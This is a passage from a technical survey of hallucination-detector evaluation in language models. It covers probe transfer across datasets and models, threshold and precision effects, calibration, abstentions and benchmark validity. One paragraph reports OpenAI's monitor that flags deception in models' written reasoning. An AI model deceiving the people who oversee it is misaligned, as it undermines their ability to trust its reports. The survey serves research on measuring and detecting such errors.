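The probes weren't trained on dialogue, which may explain their lower scores there. That can't explain the drop on summaries, because the RAGTruth training data includes them. A shared task name is evidently not enough for probes to transfer between datasets.

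The high scores on questions may partly reflect response length, since hallucinated answers tend to be longer in both datasets. Length alone has an AUROC of 0.71 on RAGTruth's question answering, though only 0.52, close to chance, on its summaries. HaluEval's false answers are much longer than its correct ones. Rathmayr and colleagues found that comparing only responses of similar length lowered their probe's overall score on RAGTruth from 0.894 to 0.881. Length therefore contributes little to the probe's overall score on RAGTruth, but that check does not cover HaluEval.

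The probes in the two studies also differed. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on responses from six models, limited the number of features and averaged the activations over the whole response. In their experiments, averaging scored at least 0.07 higher than using a single token. Dubanowska and colleagues trained on one model's responses at a time, about a sixth of the data. These differences could explain some of the contrast between SQuAD and HaluEval, but nobody has run both probes on both datasets.

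More training data doesn't make up for the wrong kind of labels. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on ordinary question answering, without passages, and labelled the answers by word overlap with a reference. For three of the four models they had 428,619 such answers, 28 times as many as in RAGTruth. On RAGTruth these probes scored 0.64 to 0.72, against 0.88 to 0.89 for probes trained on RAGTruth's human labels. The two sets of probes differed in other ways too, but the gap was still 0.08 to 0.21 after the researchers removed the largest of those differences.

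A detector can perform almost as well on a new topic when the format and labelling method stay the same. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long responses, using labels from a language model with web search. The training data covered many subjects, including some trivia. With Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe scored 0.854 on the general test questions and 0.856 on HealthBench, a set of medical questions not used in training. Semantic entropy scored 0.72 and 0.65 on the same two sets.

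Answer length made more difference. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long responses came within 0.05 of probes trained on trivia. On long responses, probes trained only on trivia trailed those trained on long responses by about 0.10, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. Most question-answering datasets have short answers, so anyone who uses their labels to train a detector for an assistant that writes paragraphs faces the larger gap.

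### Detectors that choose only a few settings

Some detectors train no classifier but still use labels to choose a layer or a few attention heads, the components that compute the attention weights. Volodichev and colleagues tested how well these choices transfer between the six sources of HaluBench. They first filtered the benchmark, because a word-based classifier that used only the answers scored 0.84 on the unfiltered version. Qwen3-8B then processed each passage, question and answer. Each source had about 150 labelled answers for choosing the layer or heads.

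Lookback Lens measures how much of the attention goes to the prompt rather than to the answer generated so far. The version used here selects up to ten attention heads using labels. LLM-Check uses labels to pick a layer, TOHA uses them to pick heads, and INTRYGUE uses them only to decide how many heads of a predefined type to use. RAUQ needs no labels. The table shows the published AUROCs averaged over the six sources.

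| Detector | Settings from the same source | Settings from one other source | Settings from the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| INTRYGUE | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LLM-Check | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TOHA | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Lookback Lens scores about as well as the best detectors when its attention heads are chosen on the test dataset, but ranks last when they are chosen on a different one. Its score on RAGTruth is 0.88 with heads chosen on RAGTruth and 0.31 with heads chosen on CovidQA. Choosing heads on five datasets at once barely helps, because the method still uses a single set of heads.

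A detector can lose little in transfer and still score poorly. INTRYGUE's average score is almost the same whichever dataset its setting comes from, but on DROP, a reading dataset, it scores between 0.38 and 0.41, even when the setting comes from DROP itself. It always treats high values as signs of hallucination, but on DROP hallucinated answers tend to have lower values. Individual results in this experiment are imprecise, so the averages are better evidence than the result for any one source dataset.

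Dubanowska and colleagues found a similar dependence in ReDeEP, which estimates whether a model is relying on the passage or on its stored knowledge. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on the Dolly dataset with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. A detector described as unsupervised can therefore benefit from labels on the test dataset.

### What leaving a dataset out does to the ranking

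In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a leave-one-out test on seven benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and CoQA. They kept the language model fixed, trained detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. Four existing trained detectors, including SAPLMA, averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. InterrogateLLM, which needs no labels and checks whether a model can reconstruct the question from the answer, averaged 0.72. Semantic entropy averaged about 0.70.

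This order is nearly the opposite of OpenHalDet's, where SAPLMA ranks second and semantic entropy 14th on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. The studies differ in more than their training data, but labels from the test dataset probably explain much of the change. OpenHalDet's ranking therefore applies when labelled answers from the intended application are available, and the order in *CHORD* is a better guide otherwise.

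*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) also reports that SAPLMA's accuracy drops significantly on datasets it was not trained on. Some probes transfer better. *ICR Probe* (2025) introduces a probe that combines changes in the activations with attention, and reports an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every dataset the probe was not trained on, ahead of SAPLMA. Tan and colleagues' probes also outperformed semantic entropy on consistent errors when transferred between SciQ and TriviaQA, so a probe can still outperform semantic entropy without labels from the dataset it is tested on.

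### Moving a probe to another model

Studies of transfer between language models, a separate problem, seem to disagree even more sharply. Deng and colleagues trained detectors on models from two of three families (Llama, Qwen and Ministral) and tested them on the third. The four existing trained detectors averaged 0.50 to 0.52 over eight models, which is no better than guessing. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models and used each probe on text from the other four, and scores typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04.

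Deng and colleagues applied the probe to the new model's activations. Obeso and colleagues instead ran the new model's text through the original model, so the probe still received the kind of activations it was trained on.

| Study | What the probe receives | Effect of a new answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues, existing detectors | The new model's internal states | AUROC near 0.50 |
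| Obeso and colleagues | A fixed model's activations as it processes the text | Loss of 0.02–0.04 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | A fixed model's activations as it processes the text | Loss of about 0.02 at most |

A probe trained on one model's activations doesn't transfer directly to another model because its weights are tied to positions in the activations, and those positions have no shared meaning across models. The 17th number may track something unrelated, such as punctuation, in one model even if it tends to rise with false answers in another. Deng and colleagues found near-chance transfer even between three models with activations of the same length, so a difference in length is not the main obstacle.

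Their own detector, CHORD, relies more on relations within a model's activations, such as how much they differ between layers and between tokens. Its training repeatedly treats one of the available models as new and favours changes that also help on that model. CHORD averaged 0.80 on the held-out families, compared with 0.72 for InterrogateLLM, and ranked first in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. So activations from different models contain comparable information about errors that an ordinary probe can't use.

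Using a fixed model avoids the problem and works for commercial models whose activations are inaccessible. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by leaving each of RAGTruth's six answering models out of the training data in turn. When they also kept the test passages out of training, AUROC changed by only 0.003 on average. All six models date from 2023, so the result may not hold for text from newer models.

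The fixed model has to process every answer, which adds computation, and it may not have learned the facts needed to check an answer. Obeso and colleagues found that all their probes did worse on text from larger models than from smaller ones. They suggest that larger models have learned some facts that a small model can't recognise as correct. Missing facts should matter less on RAGTruth, where the passage contains the evidence.

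Deng and colleagues tested new models and new benchmarks separately. They caution that their results don't cover changing both at once, which happens when a developer adopts a new model for a new task.

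## From a ranking score to errors caught in use

To use a detector, a developer chooses a threshold score above which the system warns the user, sends the answer to a reviewer or withholds it. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, summarises performance over every possible threshold. The detector with the best AUROC can therefore catch fewer errors than another detector at the threshold the developer chose.

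### Curves that cross

A detector with a lower threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall, the share of hallucinations caught, against the false alarm rate.

Suppose a narrow detector recognises only one kind of error, such as invented citations. It gives high scores to 40% of hallucinations and 2% of correct answers, and random lower scores to the rest. Its ROC curve climbs steeply to a detection rate of 40%, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. A broad detector gives high scores, in random order, to 80% of hallucinations and 20% of correct answers. Its curve starts less steeply but stays steep for longer, and it crosses the narrow detector's curve at a false alarm rate of about 11%.

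| | AUROC | Recall at 2% false alarms | Recall at 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector | 0.69 | 40% | 51% |
| Broad detector | 0.80 | 8% | 80% |

Real detectors can also rank differently by AUROC than by the share of errors they catch at a fixed false alarm rate. On CoQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the combined detector of Li, Magesh and Veeravalli had a slightly higher AUROC than lexical similarity (0.905 versus 0.899). At a 10% false alarm rate, however, lexical similarity caught 68% of hallucinations and the combined detector caught 65%, the third-best result of five. When Obeso and colleagues tested long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, token entropy and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.71, but at a 10% false alarm rate semantic entropy caught 39% of the invented details and token entropy caught 30%.

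Many products could not tolerate a false alarm rate of 10%, but measuring recall at a 2% rate takes more data. In a TruthfulQA test with 80 correct answers, 2% is only one or two answers, so a single unusual score can move the threshold a lot.

### Few errors, many false alarms

The false alarm rate is a share of the correct answers, so the number of false alarms grows as hallucinations become rarer. Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinations and flags 10% of correct answers. These are its results on 1,000 answers:

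| | Half of the answers wrong | 5% of the answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations flagged | 350 of 500 | 35 of 50 |
| Correct answers flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87.5% | 27% |
| Errors among unflagged answers | 150 of 600 (25%) | 15 of 870 (1.7%) |

The share of flags that are right is called precision. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$ (the share of answers that are hallucinations), it is

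$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

AUROC is the same in both columns, so a good AUROC on a balanced benchmark gives little information about how often a user will see a mistaken warning.

The start of the curve also matters more when hallucinations are rare. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, the narrow detector catches 20 of them with 19 false alarms. The broad detector raises 95 false alarms to catch 20, because it reaches that number only at a false alarm rate of 10%.

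### Detectors on real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates how often a general assistant makes factual errors. A grading model with web access checked responses to prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations. The models being graded could also browse the web. OpenAI found at least one major error in 22.0% of responses from o3, 20.6% from GPT-4o, 11.6% from gpt-5-main and 4.8% from gpt-5-thinking. People who checked the grader's claims agreed with it only 75% of the time, so the true rates could be rather different.

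If the detector in the table kept the same recall and false alarm rate on both models, 66% of its flags would be correct on o3's responses and 26% on gpt-5-thinking's. A detector's precision can therefore fall just because the model it monitors makes fewer errors.

*Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector built at Microsoft that checks outputs against their source text. In one month of production traffic, it flagged 3.2% of outputs, and GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags. A person confirmed a smaller share, 15 of 25 flags, or 60%, on a separate set of 630 bullet points resembling production data.

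Ten false alarms among roughly 600 correct points is a false alarm rate of about 1.7%, far below the 10% at which researchers often compare detectors. Recall is unknown because the person checked only the flagged points. The team had earlier read 500 random outputs from production and benchmark systems and found hallucinations in 34 of them (6.8%).

OpenAI also ran a monitor on its models' written reasoning to detect deception, a problem related to hallucination. The monitor flagged 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses in a set of conversations representative of production. It had 81% precision and 84% recall, but OpenAI measured both on an internal dataset and didn't state how common deception was in it, so the precision may not hold on real conversations.

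Audits of specialised systems show how many of a detector's flags can be wrong. *HalluDetect* compares its own detector with two existing ones on legal chatbot conversations. *MAM-AI* (2026) uses the detector Lynx-70B to check 2,989 answers from a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit of 606 flags. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on artificial errors in peer reviews. They then tested it on 1,161 samples of authentic human-written reviews, of which 20 (1.7%) contained hallucinations.

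| Setting | Detector | Recall | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal chatbot | LettuceDetect | 97% | 31% |
| Legal chatbot | HHEM2.1 | 98% | 28% |
| Legal chatbot | HalluDetect with GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 54% |
| Medical assistant | Lynx-70B | Not measured | 36–57% |
| Cardiology guidelines | Automatic verifier | Not measured | 47% |
| Peer reviews | Detector trained on HalluPeer | 100% | 7% |

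The peer-review detector flagged 272 samples, including all 20 hallucinations. Its false alarm rate was 22%. At that rate, its precision would have been 82% on a test with equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated samples.

Some false alarms came from kinds of text that question-answering datasets mostly lack. The legal chatbot made suggestions and asked questions, which LettuceDetect and HHEM2.1 wrongly flagged as unsupported claims. Lynx flagged refusals and incomplete answers. In the cardiology audit, 87 flags reflected differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

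### A threshold set on trivia

Suppose a developer sets a threshold on trivia so that the detector flags 2% of correct names, then uses it on paragraphs that contain ten names each. If the system flags a paragraph whenever one name exceeds the threshold, and the names' scores are independent, the false alarm rate for a fully correct paragraph is

$$1 - 0.98^{10} = 0.18.$$

A detector that checks an answer repeatedly while the model writes it has the same problem. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) describes one that has 31 checkpoints, so it caps the cumulative false alarm rate. With the cap at 30%, the detector catches 66% of hallucinations on TriviaQA and 88% on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

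Averaging over tokens has the opposite effect on the rate. The wrong answer "Lyon" in the earlier example had a perplexity of 3.33 on its own but 1.12 inside a sentence, so a threshold of 1.5 would flag only the bare name. Correct answers written as sentences also fall below the threshold, so both recall and false alarms drop.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how well thresholds transfer between datasets. They chose thresholds for every recall target from 0 to 1 on 500 labelled answers, applied them to 1,000 TriviaQA answers and averaged the gap between target and actual recall. A value of 0.10 means that recall missed its target by ten percentage points on average. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B:

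| Detector | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| SAPLMA | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| INSIDE | 0.040 | 0.096 | 0.295 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |

Self-evaluation and semantic entropy are equally accurate when the threshold comes from TriviaQA, but when it comes from GSM8K, the error for self-evaluation is more than three times as large. AUROC doesn't measure this difference because it doesn't use a threshold. Stated confidence misses its targets even when the threshold comes from the same dataset, probably because models repeat a few round numbers and no threshold can separate answers with the same score.

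### What a guaranteed false alarm rate assumes

Some methods are designed to keep the false alarm rate below a chosen limit. In the simplest version, a developer collects 999 correct answers and flags a new answer only if it scores higher than the 100th highest of them. If the new answer is correct and comes from the same source as the 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 10% chance of landing in the top 100 and raising a false alarm.

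Li, Magesh and Veeravalli prove a version of this result for several detectors at once. It holds with high probability if the calibration set is large enough, but they note that the 1,000 questions they usually use are too few for a strong guarantee. No such result guarantees recall, because the calibration set contains no hallucinations.

The argument fails if future correct answers differ from the calibration answers, as they may when users ask about new topics or a developer changes the model or its instructions. Bakman and colleagues found that typos and earlier chat turns hardly affected most detectors, but an instruction to answer confidently made many worse, especially likelihood detectors with GPT-4o-mini.

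The guarantee also holds only on average. A threshold calibrated on equal numbers of trivia and CoQA answers could wrongly flag 4% of the trivia answers and 16% of the CoQA answers and still meet a 10% limit on false alarms. Hallucinations that a grader wrongly labels as correct tend to have high scores, so they raise the threshold and more errors go undetected.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) lists methods that relax the assumption. Weighted methods give more influence to calibration examples that resemble the new questions, which requires an estimate of how the questions have changed. Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as results come in, which requires labels for at least some new answers.

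### Matching the measure to the use

If people review flagged answers, they spend more time checking correct ones when precision is low, and more errors go unflagged when recall is low. *HalluScan* (2026) chooses its threshold on separate validation data to avoid tuning it to the test data.

The area under the precision–recall curve doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it depends on how common hallucinations are. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests SelfCheckGPT on models that answer questions about medical images. With MedGemma-4B, 76.5% of answers are hallucinations, and the area is 0.77 even though SelfCheckGPT ranks answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). With LLaVA-Med-7B, 57.3% of answers are hallucinations, and the area is almost the same, at 0.76, although SelfCheckGPT ranks these answers much better (AUROC 0.76).

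If the system withholds risky answers, the relevant measures are the error rate among the answers it gives and the share it withholds. In the earlier example with 5% errors, withholding 13% of answers cuts the error rate to 1.7%, but 95 of the 130 withheld answers are correct. Bakman and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio, which averages the improvement over all shares withheld and runs from 0 for random rejection to 1 for perfect rejection. Because it is an average, it can fail to show that two detectors' curves cross, as AUROC does.

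Obeso and colleagues tested selective answering on SimpleQA by stopping Llama-3.3-70B as soon as the detector's score for any token passed a threshold. Without the detector, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds raised accuracy on the attempted questions, but thresholds low enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this impractical for real use.

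Calibration matters if people or programs treat the score as a probability. Among answers with a score of 0.8, about 80% should be hallucinations. Expected calibration error sorts $N$ answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the actual share of hallucinations:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{mean score}_b - \text{share of hallucinations}_b\right|,$$

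where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A detector that gives every answer the same score, equal to the prevalence, has an error of 0 and cannot rank anything, so calibration complements AUROC but doesn't replace it.

Calibration also depends on prevalence, the share of answers that are wrong. On a balanced test, where half the answers are wrong, a calibrated score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is wrong. If only 5% of answers are wrong in use, and the distributions of scores for right and wrong answers stay the same, those odds shrink by a factor of 19, and the probability that the answer is wrong falls to 17%.

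When a developer can estimate the harm from each mistake, expected cost combines the other quantities. If a missed hallucination costs $C_m$ and a false alarm $C_f$, the cost per answer is

$$\pi(1-r)\,C_m + (1-\pi)f\,C_f.$$

If 5% of answers are hallucinated, the narrow detector at its 2% threshold misses 30 hallucinations per 1,000 answers and raises 19 false alarms. The broad detector at its 20% threshold misses 10 and raises 190. The narrow detector is better if a miss does less than about 8.5 times as much harm as a false alarm, and the broad one is better above that. The narrow detector could therefore be the better choice for a film trivia app and the broad one for a medical assistant.

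### Abstentions

A model that replies "I don't know" has made no false claim, but it hasn't helped the user either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports the three outcomes separately for SimpleQA. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The prevalence of hallucinations in a detector test on these answers would depend on how the experimenter treats abstentions:

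| Abstentions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded, as in OpenHalDet | 54% | 76% |
| Counted as errors | 78% | 76% |
| Counted as correct | 26% | 75% |

If abstentions count as errors, a rule that flags every "I don't know" and nothing else would catch two-thirds of gpt-5-thinking-mini's supposed hallucinations without a false alarm. Its AUROC would be 0.83, even though it would catch no false statements.

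Excluding abstentions avoids this but hides how many questions go unanswered. It can also make detection harder, because a model that abstains when unsure leaves mostly confident errors for the detector to find. A user gets no answer whether the model abstains or the detector withholds the model's answer, so a product team should report the shares of all questions that end in a correct answer, a wrong answer and no answer.

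### Running cost

Li and colleagues measure the time each detector in OpenHalDet needs for 100 answers, including any extra generation and training. Repeated generation adds the most time. Drawing five extra samples of similar length makes the model produce about six times as much text, whereas perplexity reuses probabilities the model has already computed. Linear probes also take little time, because they run on activations the model produces while writing the answer.

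Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, compared four detectors on two compressed models with 3 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. They recommend lexical similarity as a low-compute option, although it still needs the five samples and only avoids running the inference model that compares their meanings. They also report that the order of the detectors reverses between the models, with a rank correlation of −0.80. This is weak evidence because one in six random orderings of four detectors would give a correlation that low or lower, and the tests contained only 12 and 5 answers graded correct.

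A detector can be too slow to use, however accurate it is. In tests by Wang and colleagues, two small specialised models took 1.2 and 1.3 seconds per request, while GPT-4 took 7.9. The Microsoft service therefore checks everything with small models and sends only the flagged 3.2% to GPT-4 for rewriting. In *MAM-AI*, GPT-5 similarly rechecks each answer that Lynx flags and counts only contradictions and unsupported additions.

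A second check can improve precision when errors are rare. In the example with 5% errors, the first detector flags 35 hallucinations and 95 correct answers. If a second detector confirms 90% of those hallucinations and only 10% of those correct answers, precision rises from 27% to 77%, while overall recall falls from 70% to 63%. The second detector needs more compute, but it runs on only 13% of the answers. The gain will be smaller if both detectors make the same mistakes, and *SHIFT-JEV* cites evidence that low-compute decision models and language-model judges often share mistakes.

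## What a benchmark suite would need

A benchmark suite helps a developer if the detector that ranks first on it is also among the best on answers the developer has yet to collect. Test designers call this predictive validity. Adding datasets or making the questions more realistic may improve predictive validity but doesn't guarantee it. *Chainpoll* (2023), which introduced a suite of four datasets called RealHall, warned that published results were not a reliable guide to which detectors would do well in practice.

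Let $U_d$ be detector $d$'s result in deployment, on whatever measure matters there, such as recall at an agreed false alarm rate. If a developer uses the suite to choose detector $s$, the cost of that choice is

$$\text{shortfall} = \max_d U_d - U_s.$$

A shortfall of 0 means that no other candidate would have done better.

Li and colleagues' OpenHalDet results illustrate the calculation if each dataset in turn is treated as a deployment. With Llama-3.1-8B, the inference version of SelfCheckGPT ranks first on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA it scores 0.666 and the best detector, MIND, scores 0.773, so a developer who chose a detector based on TriviaQA would have a shortfall of 0.107 on TruthfulQA. The table averages the shortfall over the 16 datasets other than TriviaQA.

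| How the developer chooses | Detector chosen | Average shortfall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First place on TriviaQA | SelfCheckGPT (inference) | 0.13 |
| Second place on TriviaQA | SAPLMA | 0.04 |
| Best average over all datasets except the target | SAPLMA or PRISM | 0.06 |

SAPLMA trails SelfCheckGPT by only 0.003 on TriviaQA, so a slightly different set of questions could have put SAPLMA, the much better choice, first. TriviaQA alone is an adequate guide for the other three main models, where MIND leads on TriviaQA and has the best or second-best average over all 17 datasets. A broad average mainly protects against an unlucky pick, and it still leaves a shortfall of 0.06, more than half of it from TheoremQA, Belebele and two programming datasets. The figures also favour SAPLMA and PRISM, because Li and colleagues retrained both on labelled answers from each target dataset.

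A suite with a higher rank correlation can still have a larger shortfall. Suppose five detectors score 0.85, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73 and 0.72 in deployment. A suite that swaps the top two has a correlation of 0.9 with the true order but a shortfall of 0.10. A suite that reverses the bottom three has a correlation of 0.6 and no shortfall. A developer who needs one detector should care more about the shortfall, while a researcher studying why detectors differ may prefer the correlation.

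### Testing a suite against real use

To test predictive validity, researchers would need answers from, say, 20 real applications. Before collecting any, they would commit to the detectors, their settings and thresholds, and the rule for choosing a detector using each suite's results. Otherwise they could adjust the rule until a favoured suite looked good.

The researchers would then sample later answers from each application and have people grade them against sources. They would need to include unflagged answers, because grading only flagged ones would leave out the hallucinations that every detector missed and so overstate recall. Suppose at least one detector flags 1,000 of an application's 10,000 answers. The researchers grade 500 of these and find 150 hallucinations, then grade 500 of the 9,000 unflagged answers and find 10. Each graded answer represents 2 answers in the flagged group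 and 18 in the unflagged group, so the estimated totals are 300 and 180 hallucinations. All the detectors together therefore miss an estimated 37.5% of the hallucinations.

Finally, the researchers would compare suites by average shortfall and rank correlation. Useful baselines include TriviaQA alone, OpenHalDet, a small sample of local answers and the rule "always use perplexity". The researchers should compute confidence intervals by resampling applications as well as answers, because even a million answers from one company would be weak evidence of how well a suite predicts results at another.

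Sampling error also inflates the measured shortfall, because the detector that scores highest in deployment probably does so partly by chance. If ten detectors are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 0.04, the highest score will be about 0.06 above the average. The researchers can avoid this by identifying the best detector on half of the deployment answers and measuring the shortfall on the other half.

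None of the suites described below comes with such a study. Their designers instead argue from the properties a good benchmark should have.

### Seven requirements

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes seven requirements. The benchmark should use errors that models made naturally, and people should verify the test labels. Some tasks should involve long documents of the kind a search system retrieves. Training labels should contain realistic mistakes, since developers rarely have perfect labels. The benchmark should also include both contradictions and unsupported additions, answers from several models, and several subject areas.

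None of the 23 benchmarks Chen and colleagues reviewed meets all seven requirements. Only five use retrieved documents, and none supplies ready-made noisy training labels. RAGTruth and one version of the Dolly dataset seem to lack only those labels. HaluEval meets neither of the two requirements the researchers consider essential, natural errors and human-verified labels.

The TRIVIA+ benchmark contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from supplied documents. The questions come from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. The documents average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part. Up to six people labelled each answer sentence by sentence, and an answer counted as a hallucination if any sentence was contradicted or unsupported. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46.

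To find enough hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the largest model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. They argue that this didn't make detection easier, because AUROC differed by at most 0.05 between the lowest-scoring answers and those scoring slightly higher. But both groups scored below 0.1, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on the excluded questions.

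A benchmark suite that meets all seven requirements can still contain clues about the label. In TRIVIA+, the share of hallucinations ranges from 14% on CovidQA questions to 50% on DROP questions. Going by the published counts, a rule based only on which dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.66. The detectors score between 0.73 and 0.80, so a detector trained on TRIVIA+ could get a good part of its score by recognising DROP questions.

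### How detectors did on TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues tested a few detectors on TRIVIA+ and three older benchmarks. One detector, the judge, is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which reads the document, question and answer and gives a yes-or-no verdict. The version of SelfCheckGPT below apparently compares each answer with three that Claude generates. The last detector is a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on each benchmark's labels.

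| AUROC | HaluEval | RAGTruth | Dolly | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Judge | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 1.00 | 0.87 | – | 0.78 |

Of the three detectors, SelfCheckGPT does best on Dolly and TRIVIA+ but worst by far on RAGTruth. The order on TRIVIA+ also depends on the measure. The judge has the best F1 score there, at 0.694, compared with 0.675 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.663 for Mistral. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for SelfCheckGPT and Mistral on the test set, which if anything favours those two detectors.

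The researchers report that every detector gets worse on documents longer than 5,000 characters. SelfCheckGPT's F1 falls from 0.74 on short documents to 0.51 on long ones, and the judge's falls from 0.71 to 0.62. But hallucinations are also rarer on long documents (28% compared with 40%), which lowers F1 even if a detector works equally well. If the judge's overall recall and false alarm rate stayed fixed, the lower hallucination rate alone would reduce its F1 by about 0.09, its entire observed drop. It would explain only about a third of SelfCheckGPT's drop. Long documents therefore change which detector is better, but they may not make the judge any worse.

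The experiments on label noise are relevant to how a suite should grade answers. Chen and colleagues scored the same detectors against human labels, labels from a language-model judge, and human labels with 15% flipped at random.

| F1 on TRIVIA+ | Human labels | Judge's labels | Random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge shown three examples | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
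| Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The grading judge mislabeled a quarter of the answers. Using its labels raised the score of the detector that judges with examples by 0.24, because that detector starts from the same prompt as the grader and makes the same mistakes. A suite graded this way would show judges well ahead of other detectors when the two are nearly tied.

Noise in the training labels did less harm. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, and the performance of detectors given only a few labelled examples hardly changed. One version of the paper states that realistic noise harms detection more than random noise does, but its training experiments showed no significant difference between them.

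### High scores for flagging everything

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined six types of hallucination metric on four datasets, using 37 language models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. Some metrics compare an answer with a reference or source text, and others use a trained classifier or a language-model judge. The metrics correlated weakly with one another, and most did not improve steadily as the models grew.

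The study covers 37 models, but its test of detectors is narrower than that number suggests. Kulkarni and colleagues could measure agreement with existing labels on only two of the four datasets, HaluEval and Begin. Begin is a dialogue benchmark whose responses came from much older models such as GPT-2, and HaluEval's labels reflect how ChatGPT was instructed to write each answer more than any human judgment.

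A detector's results can vary a lot even between Begin and HaluEval. A classifier called Critic scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of Begin but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute its success on Begin to its training on dialogue. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was more consistent, scoring 0.66 to 0.84.

These scores are weighted F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and faithful responses, weighted by how common each type is. A useless detector can score well on this measure. In one part of Begin, 82% of the responses are hallucinations, and K-BertScore, which measures similarity to the source text, flagged all but one of them at its best threshold. The last two columns are back-calculated from the published figures.

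| | Flagged, of 3,805 | Weighted F1 | Hallucinations caught | Faithful responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BertScore | 3,804 | 0.74 | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 1,993 | 0.71 | About 62% | About 9% |

The judge distinguishes the two kinds of response fairly well but still gets the lower score. A suite should therefore publish recall and false alarm rates for each dataset, along with the result of flagging every answer.

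### What other suites cover

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) combines 6,500 examples from datasets for inference, question answering and summarization, and tests seven deployable systems, including commercial services. The variety is valuable, but most of the hallucinations are artificial. For summarization, *HalluMix* creates them by pairing a summary with an unrelated document. It also adds ten irrelevant pieces of text to faithful examples only, so a detector trained on it could learn that extra text means a faithful answer.

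The researchers' own system, Quotient Detections, came first with an accuracy of 0.82, ahead of Lynx at 0.81. But on summaries of PubMed papers, it scored 0.63 and Lynx scored 0.91, so a medical publisher that chose the overall winner could lose 0.28 in accuracy. Without the summaries, Lynx drops from third place to fifth. The published average thus depends heavily on giving the three tasks equal weight, and few applications will have that mix.

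OpenHalDet has the widest range of tasks, but other suites fill particular gaps. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026) covers four languages and labels whether an error involves an entity, a relation or a whole sentence. *HALoGEN* has 10,923 prompts in nine domains and checks each claim in an answer against a knowledge source. *HalluScan* reports calibration error and response time as well as AUROC.

| | OpenHalDet | TRIVIA+ | HalluMix |
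|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | The model under test | Three fixed models | Mostly existing datasets, altered |
| Labels | GPT-4o-mini | People | Existing labels and construction rules |
| Types of error | Not separated | Contradicted or not mentioned | Not separated |
| Text-only or question-only detector in the comparison | No | No | No |

### A specification

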